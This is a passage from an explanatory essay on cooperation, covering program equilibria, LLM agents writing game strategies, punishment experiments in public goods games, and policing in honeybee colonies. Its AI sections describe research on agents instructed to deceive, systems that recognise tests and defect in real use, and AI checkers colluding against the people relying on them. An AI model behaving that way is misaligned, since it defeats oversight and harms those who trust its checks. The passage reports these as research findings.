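This equals 3 when q is 1. If the opponent starts from full cooperation and raises its probability of defection by a small amount x, it gains about (5 − 3)x = 2x. But the simulation also defects more often, and Oesterheld's program copies it, so the opponent loses about 3(1 − ε)x. The gain does not exceed the loss as long as 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3.

| ε | Average length of the chain between copies | Always defecting earns | Most that independent randomising earns | Best rate of defection |
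|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3 | never |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 | never |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 3.02 | one in six |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.13 | one in two |

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round. The chance of a further simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor δ. Both must be at least 1/2 to deter constant defection and at least 2/3 to deter occasional defection.

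Programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld (2022) examines this compatibility in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Suppose FairBot meets the ε program. If there is a proof that the ε program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so the ε program does too, either outright or by copying FairBot. By Löb's theorem, this conditional statement yields a proof that the ε program cooperates, so both programs cooperate. Neither programmer needed to know which method the other would use.

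Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical than proof but warn that the ε program does not work in every game. With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 1.98 new runs on average at ε = 1%, so the runs can keep multiplying. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give a version that terminates with more than two players and handles private information.

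Nobody has yet defined robustness formally. Oesterheld told AXRP that a game theorist who saw the later work at a conference found the lack of a definition strange. Everyone agrees that an extra space in a program's code should not matter, but it is much less clear how a program should respond to another program that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Too many equilibria again

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. As in repeated games, essentially any feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs can result from an equilibrium, but a single meeting is enough and the players need no patience.

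The unfair bargain from the repeated game, worth 1.5 to one player and 4 to the other, is therefore available too. One program always cooperates, the other cooperates half the time, and each defects if the other's code is not the agreed one. If each player submits a program that defects unless it gets the larger share, both defect. Barasz and colleagues list this bargaining problem as open, and they expect bargaining to be harder for three programs dividing a prize by majority than for two.

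Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. A player who faces a program that always defects cannot get a payoff above 1, however readable the code is. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to end up at mutual defection in program games, as they do in repeated games.

Duclaux and colleagues get a more hopeful result. They took eight programs, including a FairBot with a limited search, and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Always defecting remained an equilibrium, but every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. (Some of the outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. This result assumes one answer, and under the opposite assumption 96% of populations reached full cooperation.) The result may be more hopeful because these populations began with good programs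 that people had already written, while a learning algorithm has to find them.

In most of these populations, unconditional cooperators survived alongside FairBot, since everyone in a cooperative population earns the same. But any defector could exploit a population made up only of unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot would stop unconditional cooperators from accumulating, which is a better argument for it than the cold virus example.

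### Language models as readers and authors

People have held contests for programs of this kind. Oesterheld recalls an early one in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway. In a later contest, each entrant could submit up to three programs. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, realised afterwards that the best plan was to have two of them cooperate only with the third. Those two would have been deliberate versions of the kingmakers in Axelrod's first tournament.

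Language models can read code more thoroughly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

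Suppose a program cooperates when a model judges its opponent cooperative and defects otherwise, and the model is right with probability a about cooperators and defectors alike. An opponent that cooperates earns 3a on average and one that defects earns 5 − 4a, so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if a is at least 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, the cooperator earns 2.64 and the defector 1.48. Models from 2025 would be accurate enough if their accuracy carried over to this task. But nobody wrote those 239 strategies to fool a model, and an opponent with something to gain would write its program to do so.

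Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played ten rounds. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In simulated evolution based on the prisoner's dilemma results, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the other player takes their coin, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

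The programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves and work without reading code. That makes sense in a game of ten rounds, but as a result the experiment provides little evidence about single meetings.

Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formal proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, about 159,000 lines in two months, even though the programs being studied are mostly a few lines long. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Proof-checking software verified every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proofs.

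### What is new about AI players

Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that game theory needs new foundations for AI agents, and they begin by warning that even nearly aligned agents can reach a bad outcome. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then gains by dropping to 5, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both choose 0 and get 2. If each agent gave the other's payoff at least a third as much weight as its own, neither would gain by undercutting at 7.

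Repetition and mutual disarmament can also help human players, though code may make it easier to give up options step by step and verifiably. An AI agent may also face an exact copy of itself, a situation that hardly arises for people. The agent should cooperate if it reasons that its copy will do whatever it does, but defect if it reasons that its choice cannot cause the copy's choice. Philosophers have argued for decades over which reasoning is right. The dispute doesn't arise in program equilibrium, which concerns what the people who submit the programs should do. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this a limitation because they would also like to know how the agent itself should learn and reason.

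An AI agent may also be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation. Suppose one player can give another $10, which triples to $30, and the recipient can return any amount of it. A selfish recipient returns nothing, so a selfish giver gives nothing. But if the giver can simulate the recipient first, a recipient holding $30 has to consider that it may be the simulation, in which case returning nothing would cost the real recipient the money. Philosophers disagree about how likely the recipient should consider this. If the giver runs one simulation with probability 1/2 and otherwise none, some think the recipient should assign a probability of 1/2 to there being no simulation, and others think 1/3.

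Conitzer and Oesterheld offer this as a research agenda, and it contains more questions than results. They do point out that AI developers, unlike Hobbes's subjects, can let others inspect an agent's decision procedure before anyone has to trust the agent.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

Everything so far assumes that each program reads the code the other player will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes are the equilibria of the original game, at least when players do not randomise over programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

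Partial verification can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a cheat displays a cooperative program but runs one that defects, and an inspection exposes the swap before play with probability v. The cheat gets 1 if exposed and 5 if not, so cheating gains nothing if v is at least 1/2. Exposure lowers the cheat's payoff by 4, so inspection with v = 1/2 has the same effect as the earlier fine of 4 imposed on half of defectors.

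Neural networks make inspection much harder. Their code mostly performs arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. Simulating a network doesn't require understanding it, but simulation works only if the network behaves the same in simulation as in the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing a system from outside. Such testing deters cheating only if the system cannot distinguish tests from real use, because a system that recognises a test can cooperate during it and defect afterwards.

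Their simulations suggest that programs can cooperate despite some uncertainty about each other. They gave the programs partial information about their opponents and had them cooperate only when at least 80% sure of facing a program they would cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, there was only mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every population reached it. Duclaux and colleagues consider this transparency as much a danger as a benefit, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work could use it to collude against the people relying on them.

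Rivals may also have good reasons not to share their code, which can contain trade secrets and security flaws. A third party that both trust could inspect the two systems and confirm that each runs what its owner claims. This verifier needs far less power than Hobbes's sovereign because the programs punish defection themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more powerful authority, a financial regulator that cannot detect a harmful trading strategy in the real market. It places copies of trading agents in a simulated market and fines those that use the strategy there, in real money. An agent that might be in the simulation then has reason to avoid the strategy in the real market too.

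Even the weaker verifier could sell false certificates. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who uses one to defect gains 2, and the other player loses 3. The verifier could charge up to 2 for a false certificate, unless it stood to lose more by being found out.

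## Laboratory groups that hand over the power to punish

Many experimenters add a second stage to each round of a public goods game so that players can punish only the offender. In this stage, players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Standard theory predicts that this peer punishment will change nothing if players know which round is the last. A selfish player will not pay to punish in that round, so cooperation unravels as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

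Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that letting players punish one another makes a large difference. Their 112 students played a four-player public goods game, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, for ten rounds, and knew the number of rounds in advance. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. The first two points cost the punisher a token each, and later ones cost more. If three players contribute everything, one point from each of them cuts a lone free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 the free rider would have earned by contributing.

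These were the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | No punishment: all rounds | No punishment: last round | Punishment: all rounds | Punishment: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had been punished. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Players punished someone more heavily the further that person's contribution fell below the others' average. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, which makes people carry out threats that a calculating player would drop. Their *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) reports another experiment usually cited for the result.

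Peer punishment has well-documented limits, several of which are listed in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016). It works only if the target loses enough money for each small amount the punisher spends. Free riders sometimes punish cooperators out of spite or revenge, which *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) examines. Many contributors are also second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others. Punishing also destroys money. In many experiments of six or ten rounds, groups that could punish ended up poorer than groups that could not, although in longer games the threat alone is mostly enough to keep people contributing. People seem even less keen to punish outside the laboratory. For example, commuters hardly ever assault fare-dodgers, as *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen,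 Röhl and Milinski, 2012) points out.

### Paying for the police in advance

In the first public goods experiment with punishment, Yamagishi's *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986), players decided whether to pay into a punishment fund before they decided whether to contribute to the common pot. This is called pool punishment, and like a police force, it costs money even when nobody breaks a rule. Peer punishment costs nothing once everyone behaves, which raises the question of why a group would choose the fund.

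*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) presents an evolutionary model in which players copy whoever earns more. Groups of five, drawn at random from a population of 100, can undertake a joint project, and a player who contributes 1 produces 3 for the other members to share. Players can contribute without punishing, free-ride, contribute and punish free riders afterwards, or contribute and pay 0.7 into a punishment fund beforehand. They can also stay out and earn a guaranteed 1. If everyone contributes, each earns 2, or 1.3 after paying into the fund.

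If only free riders are fined, peer punishers make up about 95% of the population in the long run and the fund is almost never established. If contributors who don't pay for punishment are also fined, everyone ends up paying into the fund. These are limiting results for players who strictly imitate success and rarely experiment. When everyone contributes, peer punishers look the same as people who would never punish, so the number of non-punishers can drift upwards unnoticed until free riders go unpunished. A fund exposes non-payers immediately, because everyone has paid or refused before the project starts. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

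Both kinds of punishment get started in the model only if players can stay out of the game. If the game is compulsory, free riders take over for good. If it is optional, players abandon a project that free riders have ruined. A few contributors can then do better than those who stayed out, and each time this happens, punishers get another chance. In *Sanctions as honest signals* (2014), Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues confirm with a later model that pool punishment needs both second-order fines and the freedom to stay out, unless the money already invested in an institution also works as a signal. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave real players a related choice, between playing with and without peer punishment.

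Traulsen and colleagues tested the model with 100 volunteers in groups of five. In each round, a player could take a safe €0.40 or join the project, and those who joined could put in €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and split it among everyone who had joined. Peer punishers decided after seeing the contributions, and paid €0.50 per free rider to take €1 from each. Pool punishers decided before seeing the contributions, and paid €0.50 to an organisation that the experimenters called the police, which took €1 from every free rider for each player who had paid. Both kinds of punisher could target only a type of behaviour, not a particular person.

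After two practice games, the main game ran for 25 rounds. Only free riders paid fines in the first ten rounds. From round 11 on, contributors who hadn't punished paid the same fines as free riders. Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only the police, and eight had both.

Extending the fines made no significant difference to the groups with peer punishment alone. In groups with the police alone, cooperation rose, but average payoffs fell by about a third. The eight groups with both had used little punishment in the first ten rounds, though slightly more pool than peer punishment, which the model had not predicted. After the change, peer punishment almost disappeared. In the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time, and three or more players never used peer punishment in the same round. Free riding became rarer, but cooperation had already been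 high, so these groups gained little from the extra expense. The highest average payoff in the experiment was €0.79 a round, compared with about €0.51 with second-order fines.

The payoffs show why the players didn't go back. These figures assume that all five join the project:

| What the group does | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| All contribute, and nobody pays for the police | €1.05 each |
| One free-rides, and nobody pays for the police | €1.24 for the free rider |
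| All contribute and pay for the police | €0.55 each |
| All contribute, but one refuses to pay for the police | −€2.95 for the one who refuses |

Contributing without police is best for the group, but it isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because a player gains 19 cents by free riding. Contributing and paying for the police is an equilibrium, because a player who refuses to pay saves 50 cents but loses €4 in fines. If four of the five players stop paying, the police funded by the fifth still fine each of them €1, twice what they save. In the overheated prison, two rebels could make themselves better off, but here all five players must stop paying, and each would then be tempted to free ride again. The players therefore stayed close to €0.55 a round, only a little above the €0.40 they could have earned by staying out.

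The cost of stability depends on the price of the police, which Traulsen and colleagues deliberately set high. If the police had been cheap, the stable outcome would also have been nearly the best one, and the experiment could not have shown which of the two people choose. Traulsen and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer pool punishment is more doubtful, because the experimenters, not the players, decided that anyone who didn't pay for the police would lose up to €4. A later experiment by Hilbe and colleagues (2014) provides better evidence of a preference. According to Gross and colleagues, its participants tended to vote for institutions that also punish non-payers.

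Fining people who don't help fund an enforcer turns the funding decision from a public goods game into a stag hunt. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) illustrates this with four players who can each keep one token or give it to a fund that fines only those who kept theirs. If each token in the fund removes one token in total from the players who kept theirs, a player does better to give when all three others give, and better to keep when at most one does. If each token removes three, a player does better to give once two others do.

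They then asked whether a fund with limited money should first fine free riders, whose contributions it is meant to raise, or people who don't pay into the fund. Groups of four played 15 rounds of the public goods game that Fehr and Gächter used, with nine extra tokens per player that could go to the fund. When each token in the fund removed one token from an offender, funds that fined free riders first ran short of money, and contributions to the public good stayed low. Funds that fined non-payers first collected enough to fine free riders too, and only these groups reached high contributions. When each token removed three, the order did not matter.

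One of the funds fined only players who did not pay into it. It collected about as much money as the successful fund but did not produce high contributions, so players were in effect paying only to avoid its fines. Even the successful groups earned no more than the others. Full cooperation adds 12 tokens to each player's earnings in this game, but full support for the fund costs nine.

### Handing power to one member

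The experimenters set the rules of these funds. People without an institution may still find an enforcer if one of them is visibly better placed to act. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, studied groups of four in which one member could steal half of what each of the others had. Any of the three victims could pay to undo the whole theft, but a second victim's payment was wasted.

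Suppose undoing the theft costs whoever acts half of what each victim lost. All three victims want it undone, but each would rather someone else paid. If each of the others does nothing with probability q, a victim who waits gets the money back with probability 1 − q², while one who acts is certain to get it back but pays half of it. The two choices are equally good when q² = 1/2, so q is about 0.71. In this equilibrium, there is a 35% chance that all three wait and the thief keeps everything. The real players did somewhat better, letting 27% of thefts stand.

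When one of the three victims could reverse a theft at a slightly lower cost than the other two, the group usually left the job to that person without discussion. Victims reversed 81% of thefts, up from 73% when their costs were equal. Exactly one person acted, so that no money was wasted, in 66% of thefts, up from 50%. Even when reversing a theft cost every victim more than they had lost, having one lower-cost victim raised the share of thefts reversed from 44% to 60%. Once the experimenters added a penalty for the thief, the theft rate ranged from 63%, when acting lost money and all victims had equal costs, to 21%, when acting was profitable and one victim had a lower cost.

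The design of that experiment determined the strong member's strength, whereas Gross and colleagues let groups create a strong member, a close laboratory analogue of Hobbes's covenant. They put 350 students into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 units of money, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally, so each contributed unit returned only 0.3 to the giver. Players could then assign up to ten punishment points at one unit each. Each point did damage equal to the punisher's power, which began at 1.

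In 27 of the groups, players could give some or all of their power to other members at the start of each round, from the third round on. The transfer was free, and they could take the power back in the next round. In another 16 groups, everyone's power stayed at 1. The last 27 groups were controls, each paired with one of the groups that could transfer power. Their members went through the same changes in power as their counterparts but had no say in them.

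Members in all three conditions began by contributing about half of their endowments. Contributions then fell by about 0.28 units a round with fixed power and rose slightly with voluntary transfers. The groups with copied power also had strong members, but they did not differ reliably from the groups with fixed power. Concentrated power therefore doesn't explain the improvement by itself, but it helped when members had chosen who would hold it.

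Players tended to give more power to those who had contributed at least the average in the first round or punished free riders in the second. Both rounds took place before anyone knew that power would become transferable. Most of those who gave power away were cooperators who didn't like punishing. In a public goods game without transfers they would be second-order free riders, but here they could help by giving power to someone willing to punish. Players who gave up power were no more likely to be punished. Free riders also began contributing more when they saw one person accumulating power, before they were fined.

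Concentrating the power to punish matters because it lets one player cancel the gain from free riding. A free rider who keeps all 20 units gains 14. At a power of 1, taking back those 14 units requires 14 points, more than any one player can assign. A player who holds the whole group's power of 5 needs only three.

The most powerful members earned less than the group average, but they may still have profited from punishing, so their lower earnings are weaker evidence against selfish motives than Gross and colleagues suggest. If a free rider starts contributing 20 units, every member gains 6 a round, including the punisher, who at a power of 5 has spent 3. The punisher comes out ahead but still earns less than the others, who gain the same 6 without spending anything. To tell whether the powerful made a sacrifice, we would have to know what they would have earned if nobody had punished.

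In 17 of the 27 voluntary groups, cooperation rose over time, and in the other ten it fell. The failing groups started out about as cooperative as the others, since first-round contributions were similar, and for the first two-thirds of the game they transferred about as much power. The groups differed in who received it, with successful groups increasingly concentrating power in one member who had a record of punishing free riders. In the failing groups, members sent power away from the centre or round in circles, and the most reliable punisher was less often the most powerful. Gross and colleagues compared the groups after the event, so causation may partly run the other way, with members abandoning a punisher once cooperation had begun to collapse.

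Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, the powerful players here held their position for one round at a time. They also couldn't profit from it, since punishment destroyed money instead of transferring it. So the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when an enforcer can keep some of the fines.

### Enforcers who can profit

In *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (2016), Ozono, Jin and colleagues gave leaders that opportunity. Each group had five followers and a leader, who kept the post for 15 rounds. In every round, each follower could contribute 100 tokens to a pot, which the experimenters doubled and split among the followers. Each follower could also give the leader 20 tokens. The leader could spend these tokens on punishment, removing two tokens from a follower for each one spent, and kept the rest.

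In 18 other groups, the leader received a fixed sum from the experimenters instead, and so got nothing back for tokens spent on punishment. These leaders punished less, and none of their groups reached average contributions of 80%, compared with eight of the 27 groups with paying followers. The difference in average contributions between the two conditions was not statistically significant, because groups with paying followers tended to do either very well or very badly.

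Outcomes varied with whom the leader punished. Ten leaders punished both free riders and followers who didn't pay them, and their groups had the highest contributions and the most support for the leader. Seven punished only free riders. These leaders were the most public-spirited, but followers had little reason to pay them, so the leaders ran out of money and cooperation stayed low. Five punished only followers who didn't pay them. They did nothing to increase the pot, but their earnings did not differ significantly from those of the successful leaders. They earned an average of 42.8 more tokens a round than their followers, compared with 5.2 for leaders who punished both. The researchers did not assign these styles, so followers' behaviour may have shaped them as well as the reverse.

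The payoffs gave a leader no incentive to avoid the racket. A leader whose followers all pay, and who never needs to punish, earns 220 tokens a round whether or not the followers contribute. The followers earn 200 each if they contribute and 100 each if they don't.

Those leaders still had some reason not to punish at random, because the tokens they spent on punishment came out of their own earnings. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) reversed that incentive by paying people to punish. One player received $20 and could keep it all or split it evenly with a second player. A third player could then remove money from the first, and in some conditions received a bonus for doing so.

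In the first experiment, 950 participants played once. About 58% of players shared when there was no punisher, 59% when there was an unpaid one, and 49% when there was a paid one. Whether the punisher could remove $5 or $10 made no difference. In a second experiment, 668 participants played for 12 rounds. With paid punishers, sharing dropped in the first round, before the punishers had acted.

Paid punishers in the repeated game did punish more often, and they punished both kinds of player more:

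| | Punished players who kept everything | Punished players who shared | Deterrent if the punisher can remove $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid punisher | 51% | 8% | $4.30 |
| Paid punisher | 72% | 23% | $4.90 |

The last column is the deterrent (p − e)F, where p and e are the two punishment rates. By that measure, payment made punishment a slightly better deterrent, yet people shared less. A selfish player should keep the money in either case, since a deterrent of $4.90 is well below the $10 that sharing costs. The experiment therefore mainly tested how punishment affects people who might share for other reasons. A larger fine might have produced a different result.

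Alam and Rai think that paying punishers weakens the moral message of a fine. Offenders can take a fine from someone with nothing to gain as a sign that their behaviour was wrong, but a punisher who earns a bonus might only have wanted the money. In a survey experiment, 72% of people who imagined a paid punisher thought the game was about maximising earnings, compared with 53% of those who imagined an unpaid one. In a third experiment, 994 participants faced a programmed punisher who always fined players for keeping the money and never for sharing. Sharing rose over eight rounds with both paid and unpaid punishers, but it stayed lower with paid punishers, and the gap did not narrow.

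Limiting whom the punisher could fine worked better. When Alam and Rai told players that the punisher could fine only those who kept everything, sharing increased in both conditions, and more so with paid punishers. They conclude that this rule eliminates the harm from paying punishers, though elsewhere in the paper they count it among the measures that only partly mitigate that harm. The rule both protects fair players from fines and makes clear to everybody what the fines are for, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

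Recipients did not foresee that a paid punisher could leave them with less money. Alam and Rai asked 399 of them which arrangement they would choose to earn as much as possible. A paid punisher was the most popular choice at 42.5%, while 33% chose no punisher and 24.5% chose an unpaid one. They reasoned that payment would lead to more punishment, which would lead to more sharing. But a paid punisher who could remove $10 would have left them with an expected $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher.

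All the participants in these experiments were American. Dividing a fixed $20 also isn't strictly a social dilemma, because sharing doesn't increase the pair's total. Alam and Rai report that the basic effect also appeared in a public goods game.

### Who should punish, and on what terms

Taken together, the experiments give less reason to oppose paying enforcers than Alam and Rai's title suggests. The leaders who kept their followers' unspent money punished free riders more than leaders on a fixed sum did, and in the best groups the followers did well too. The bonus in Alam and Rai's games rose with every fine, whereas the leaders had to pay for each fine, and only two of the 27 fined a follower who had both contributed and paid. This suggests paying enforcers an amount that does not rise with the number of people they punish, which rules out ticket quotas and letting police departments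 keep what they confiscate.

Choosing who holds the power to punish matters as much as setting their pay. In the groups that Gross and colleagues studied, concentrating the same amount of power in one person worked when members had chosen that person and failed when they hadn't. A record of punishing free riders at one's own expense was a good sign in a candidate, because it is hard to fake without bearing that expense. But members can see such a record only in a small group where they watch each other for many rounds, and these experiments haven't shown that thousands of strangers could choose as well.

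The hardest problem is how members can withdraw their support from an enforcer. If they can stop paying without a penalty, some will do so to save money, and the enforcer will run out of funds, as happened to the leaders who punished only free riders. A fine for stopping keeps the enforcer funded, but it also takes away the members' means of disciplining an enforcer who neglects the job. Traulsen's players could not get rid of an expensive police force, and followers of the self-serving leaders kept paying and got nothing in return.

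Gross and colleagues' players escaped this dilemma because giving away their power to punish cost them nothing. Nobody saved money by keeping it, so there was no need to fine people who did, and players could take it back whenever they liked. The volunteer who held the power paid for the punishments. That works for a few units of money over 20 rounds, but a full-time enforcer would need a salary, and the dilemma returns as soon as someone has to pay it.

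Gross and colleagues suggest a further experiment in which powerful members receive a larger share of the public good. An enforcer would then earn more when people cooperate and nothing extra from fining them, so running a racket would lose its appeal. But the enforcer could still demand an ever larger share, or fine an innocent person when it was convenient. Alam and Rai addressed wrongful fines with a rule built into the game, which the punisher could not break. Outside a laboratory, an enforcer can break such a rule unless someone else can stop them.

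## Policing in honeybee colonies and animal bodies

Experimenters can set the size of a fine, but they cannot easily measure how much players care about one another. In animals, biologists can measure a close equivalent, genetic relatedness, which has the same role in evolution as the alignment weight α has in a game. They can therefore use insect colonies and animal bodies to test whether enforcement can substitute for alignment, as the trade-off between α and the expected fine implies.

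The connection is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result, because the relative is likely to carry the same gene. If the helper has C fewer offspring and the relative has B more, natural selection favours helping when rB > C, where r is the relatedness between them. For human brothers and sisters, r is 1/2, so B has to be more than twice C. Similarly, a player with alignment weight α helps when αB > C. The animals don't need to know or care about the rule, because natural selection makes genes for the more successful behaviour more common over many generations.

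### Why honeybee workers destroy each other's eggs

Honeybees have conflicting interests, although Hobbes thought that bees needed no enforcer. In each colony, one queen lays nearly all the eggs and thousands of her daughters do the work. The workers cannot mate, but they have functioning ovaries, and an unfertilised egg develops into a male. A worker could therefore produce sons of her own instead of rearing her mother's.

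Males have no father, and they pass on all their genes to every daughter. A worker's relatedness to each kind of male follows from this:

1. She passes half her genes to her own son, so she is related to him by 1/2.
2. Half of her genes come from the queen, and a son of the queen carries each of these with probability 1/2. She is related to him by 1/4.
3. Two workers with the same father share everything they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from the queen, which makes 3/4. Workers with different fathers share only 1/4.
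4. If the queen has k mates who father equal numbers of workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/k. Their average relatedness is 1/4 + 1/(2k).
5. A worker passes on half her genes to a son, so the other workers are related to him by 1/8 + 1/(4k) on average.

The last figure falls below 1/4 once k exceeds 2, and a worker's genes then do better if she destroys another worker's egg and the colony rears a son of the queen instead.

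| Queen's mates (k) | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son | Effect of relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Favours sparing the egg |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Favours destroying the egg |

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, but a worker is still twice as closely related to her own son as to a son of the queen. Natural selection therefore favours workers that lay eggs and destroy other workers' eggs, so each worker can both cheat and police the others. Like Hume's magistrates, she has her own interest in enforcing the rule, and removing an egg takes so little effort that she saves almost nothing by leaving the job to others.

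Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested the prediction by transferring eggs into honeybee colonies. After a day, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (*Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006). The workers could evidently tell the two kinds apart, though they also removed more than half of the queen-laid eggs. Many of these errors probably occurred because the eggs had been moved with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. In undisturbed combs, workers wrongly remove about 10% of the queen's eggs in the cells where males develop, and the queen replaces most of them.

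Workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a honeybee colony, but only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Few workers try to lay, and of 10,634 that researchers dissected, 0.07% had active ovaries. Policing can keep laying rare through natural selection, even if no worker learns from losing an egg. A worker that lays does less work and has almost no surviving sons, so genes for laying become rarer.

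### Colonies with and without police

To judge what policing achieves, we need to know how many workers would lay eggs without it. A worker who switches from working to laying competes with the other layers for a limited number of places in the brood, and the colony rears fewer young because it has lost her labour. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, use Hamilton's rule to find where these effects balance. In a large colony without policing, laying stops paying once the share of layers reaches

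(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where r is the average relatedness among workers. This gives 14% for one mate, 33% for two and 54% for ten. Alignment alone would therefore keep nearly half of all honeybee workers at their jobs, and the colony would still function, though less efficiently.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, the only species for which the necessary data existed. They counted workers with active ovaries as layers. Their measure of policing is 100% if no worker-laid eggs survive and 0% if these survive as often as the queen's. They also looked at colonies that had lost their queen, where workers stop policing and rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out. These are six of the ten species, with the formula's prediction for each:

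| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Layers, with queen | Layers, without queen | Predicted without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% | 54% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% | 32% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% | 19% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8% | 8% | 17% |
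| Paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% | 14% |

In colonies with a queen, the share of workers that laid eggs fell steeply as policing became more effective (correlation −0.94). It rose with relatedness (0.82), whereas alignment alone should have made closer relatives lay less. In colonies without a queen, closer relatives did lay less (−0.79). Alignment therefore does restrain workers, but policing hides its effect in colonies with a queen. The least aligned workers in these colonies lay the least, partly because low relatedness among workers makes policing more beneficial.

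Ten species is a small sample, and policing and relatedness are correlated (−0.60), which makes it hard to separate their effects. Comparing colonies of the same species with and without a queen avoids this problem, but losing the queen changes more than the policing, because the workers soon have none of her young left to rear. The Norwegian wasp also fits the theory poorly. Its workers lose 94% of the eggs they lay, relative to the queen's, yet just as many workers lay when she is present as when she is gone.

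Biologists also disagree about why policing evolved. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, object that most work has neglected how much reproducing workers harm the colony. If the harm is great enough, selection can favor policing even when the queen has one mate. Across 50 species, they found no effect of relatedness on the proportion of males that were workers' sons. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report a later comparison of 90 species that did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. There are exceptions in both groups. The hornet polices although its relatedness corresponds to only about 1.2 mates. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant* reports that workers were the mothers of 12 of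 18 males in one colony of an Australian ant whose queen had the equivalent of 3.5 mates. The nest's many scattered chambers may have let these workers reproduce unnoticed.

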